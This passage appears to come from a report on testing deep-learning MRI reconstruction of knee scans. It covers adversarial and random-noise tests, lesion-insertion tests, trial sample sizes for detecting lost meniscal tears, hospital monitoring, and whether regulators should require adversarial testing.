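A fair attack in step 2 uses the same perturbation limit and number of restarts for both methods, with a search designed for each. Testers should measure damage to the lesion as well as to the whole image, and should lengthen the search until the damage stops growing, since a short search can make a fragile method look stable. The noise levels should start from the scanner's measured noise, so that the results in step 3 apply to ordinary scans.

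In step 3, 3,000 draws without a failure put the failure rate below 0.1% for that scan only. Another patient's anatomy may be more vulnerable, so the testers should include the scans that did worst in step 2. If random noise never causes the damage that an attack can cause, the weakness probably has little clinical importance.

Step 4 needs pairs of scans, one with a lesion and one without, and the lesion must change the raw data as a real one would. A bright square is easy to insert, but reconstructing it correctly is little evidence that the method would preserve a thin tear. The smallest lesion the method is claimed to show should be tested at many positions and with several sets of sampled k-space lines, because both can affect whether it appears in the reconstructed image.

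The movement tests in step 5 could use volunteers who move on instruction during both the old scan and the learned scan. The comparison should count the learned scan's shorter length in its favor, since it gives patients less time to move.

A prospective trial needs more patients than the existing knee studies had. Showing that a network loses fewer than 1% of meniscal tears takes about 300 patients with tears if it loses none, and about 475 if it loses one. If 40% of participants have a tear, the trial would need 750 participants in the first case and nearly 1,200 in the second. Each patient should have a conventional scan and a deep-learning scan in random order, and radiologists should read them separately without knowing which is which. In the 2023 knee study, the conventional scan always came first, so patients may have been more restless during the deep-learning scan. Surgical findings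 can settle some disagreements, although surgical patients are not typical of everyone who has a scan.

Monitoring cannot rely on complaints alone, because a missing lesion leaves no visible trace and neither the doctor nor the patient has a reason to report it. Hospitals could give a random 1% of patients both a conventional scan and the scan that the network reconstructs. In a group of hospitals that carried out 100,000 knee examinations a year, 1,000 patients would have both. If 300 of them had a meniscal tear each year and the network removed none of the tears from its images, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of tears lost would be about 1% after one year and 0.33% after three. The count would restart after any major software update.

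### Whether approval should depend on an adversarial test

A regulator could refuse approval to any product whose images degrade too much under an adversarial attack. The usual objection is that a scanner has no attacker, but there are two more practical ones. First, for every method that Genzel and colleagues tested, random noise did far less harm than an attack of the same size, so failing an attack is weak evidence that patients would be harmed. Second, nobody has established a noise level or an amount of image degradation at which a product becomes unsafe.

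A fixed limit could also exclude methods that hospitals already use. Zhang and colleagues produced visible failures in SENSE, GRAPPA and compressed sensing at R = 4. If a regulator applied the limit only to learned methods, it might keep a safer new product off the market and leave an equally vulnerable old one in use.

Manufacturers would have an incentive to search badly for attacks, because a test that found none would count as a pass. Even without that incentive, researchers have often overestimated robustness, as Croce and Hein found for image classifiers. Manufacturers might also pass by using adversarial training, which can worsen the images from clean scans.

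An adversarial attack needs only stored scans and computing time, and it can find a vulnerable ligament or lesion that a trial of 170 patients would probably miss. Testers can then check whether the weakness also appears with random noise, different sampling patterns and real patients. These are reasons to require manufacturers to run the attack and publish the result next to that of the classical method, without setting a universal pass mark. An independent laboratory should run the search, since it gains nothing from failing to find a weakness. Approval would then depend on the tests with lesions, supported scanners and radiologists, which measure harm to patients more directly.
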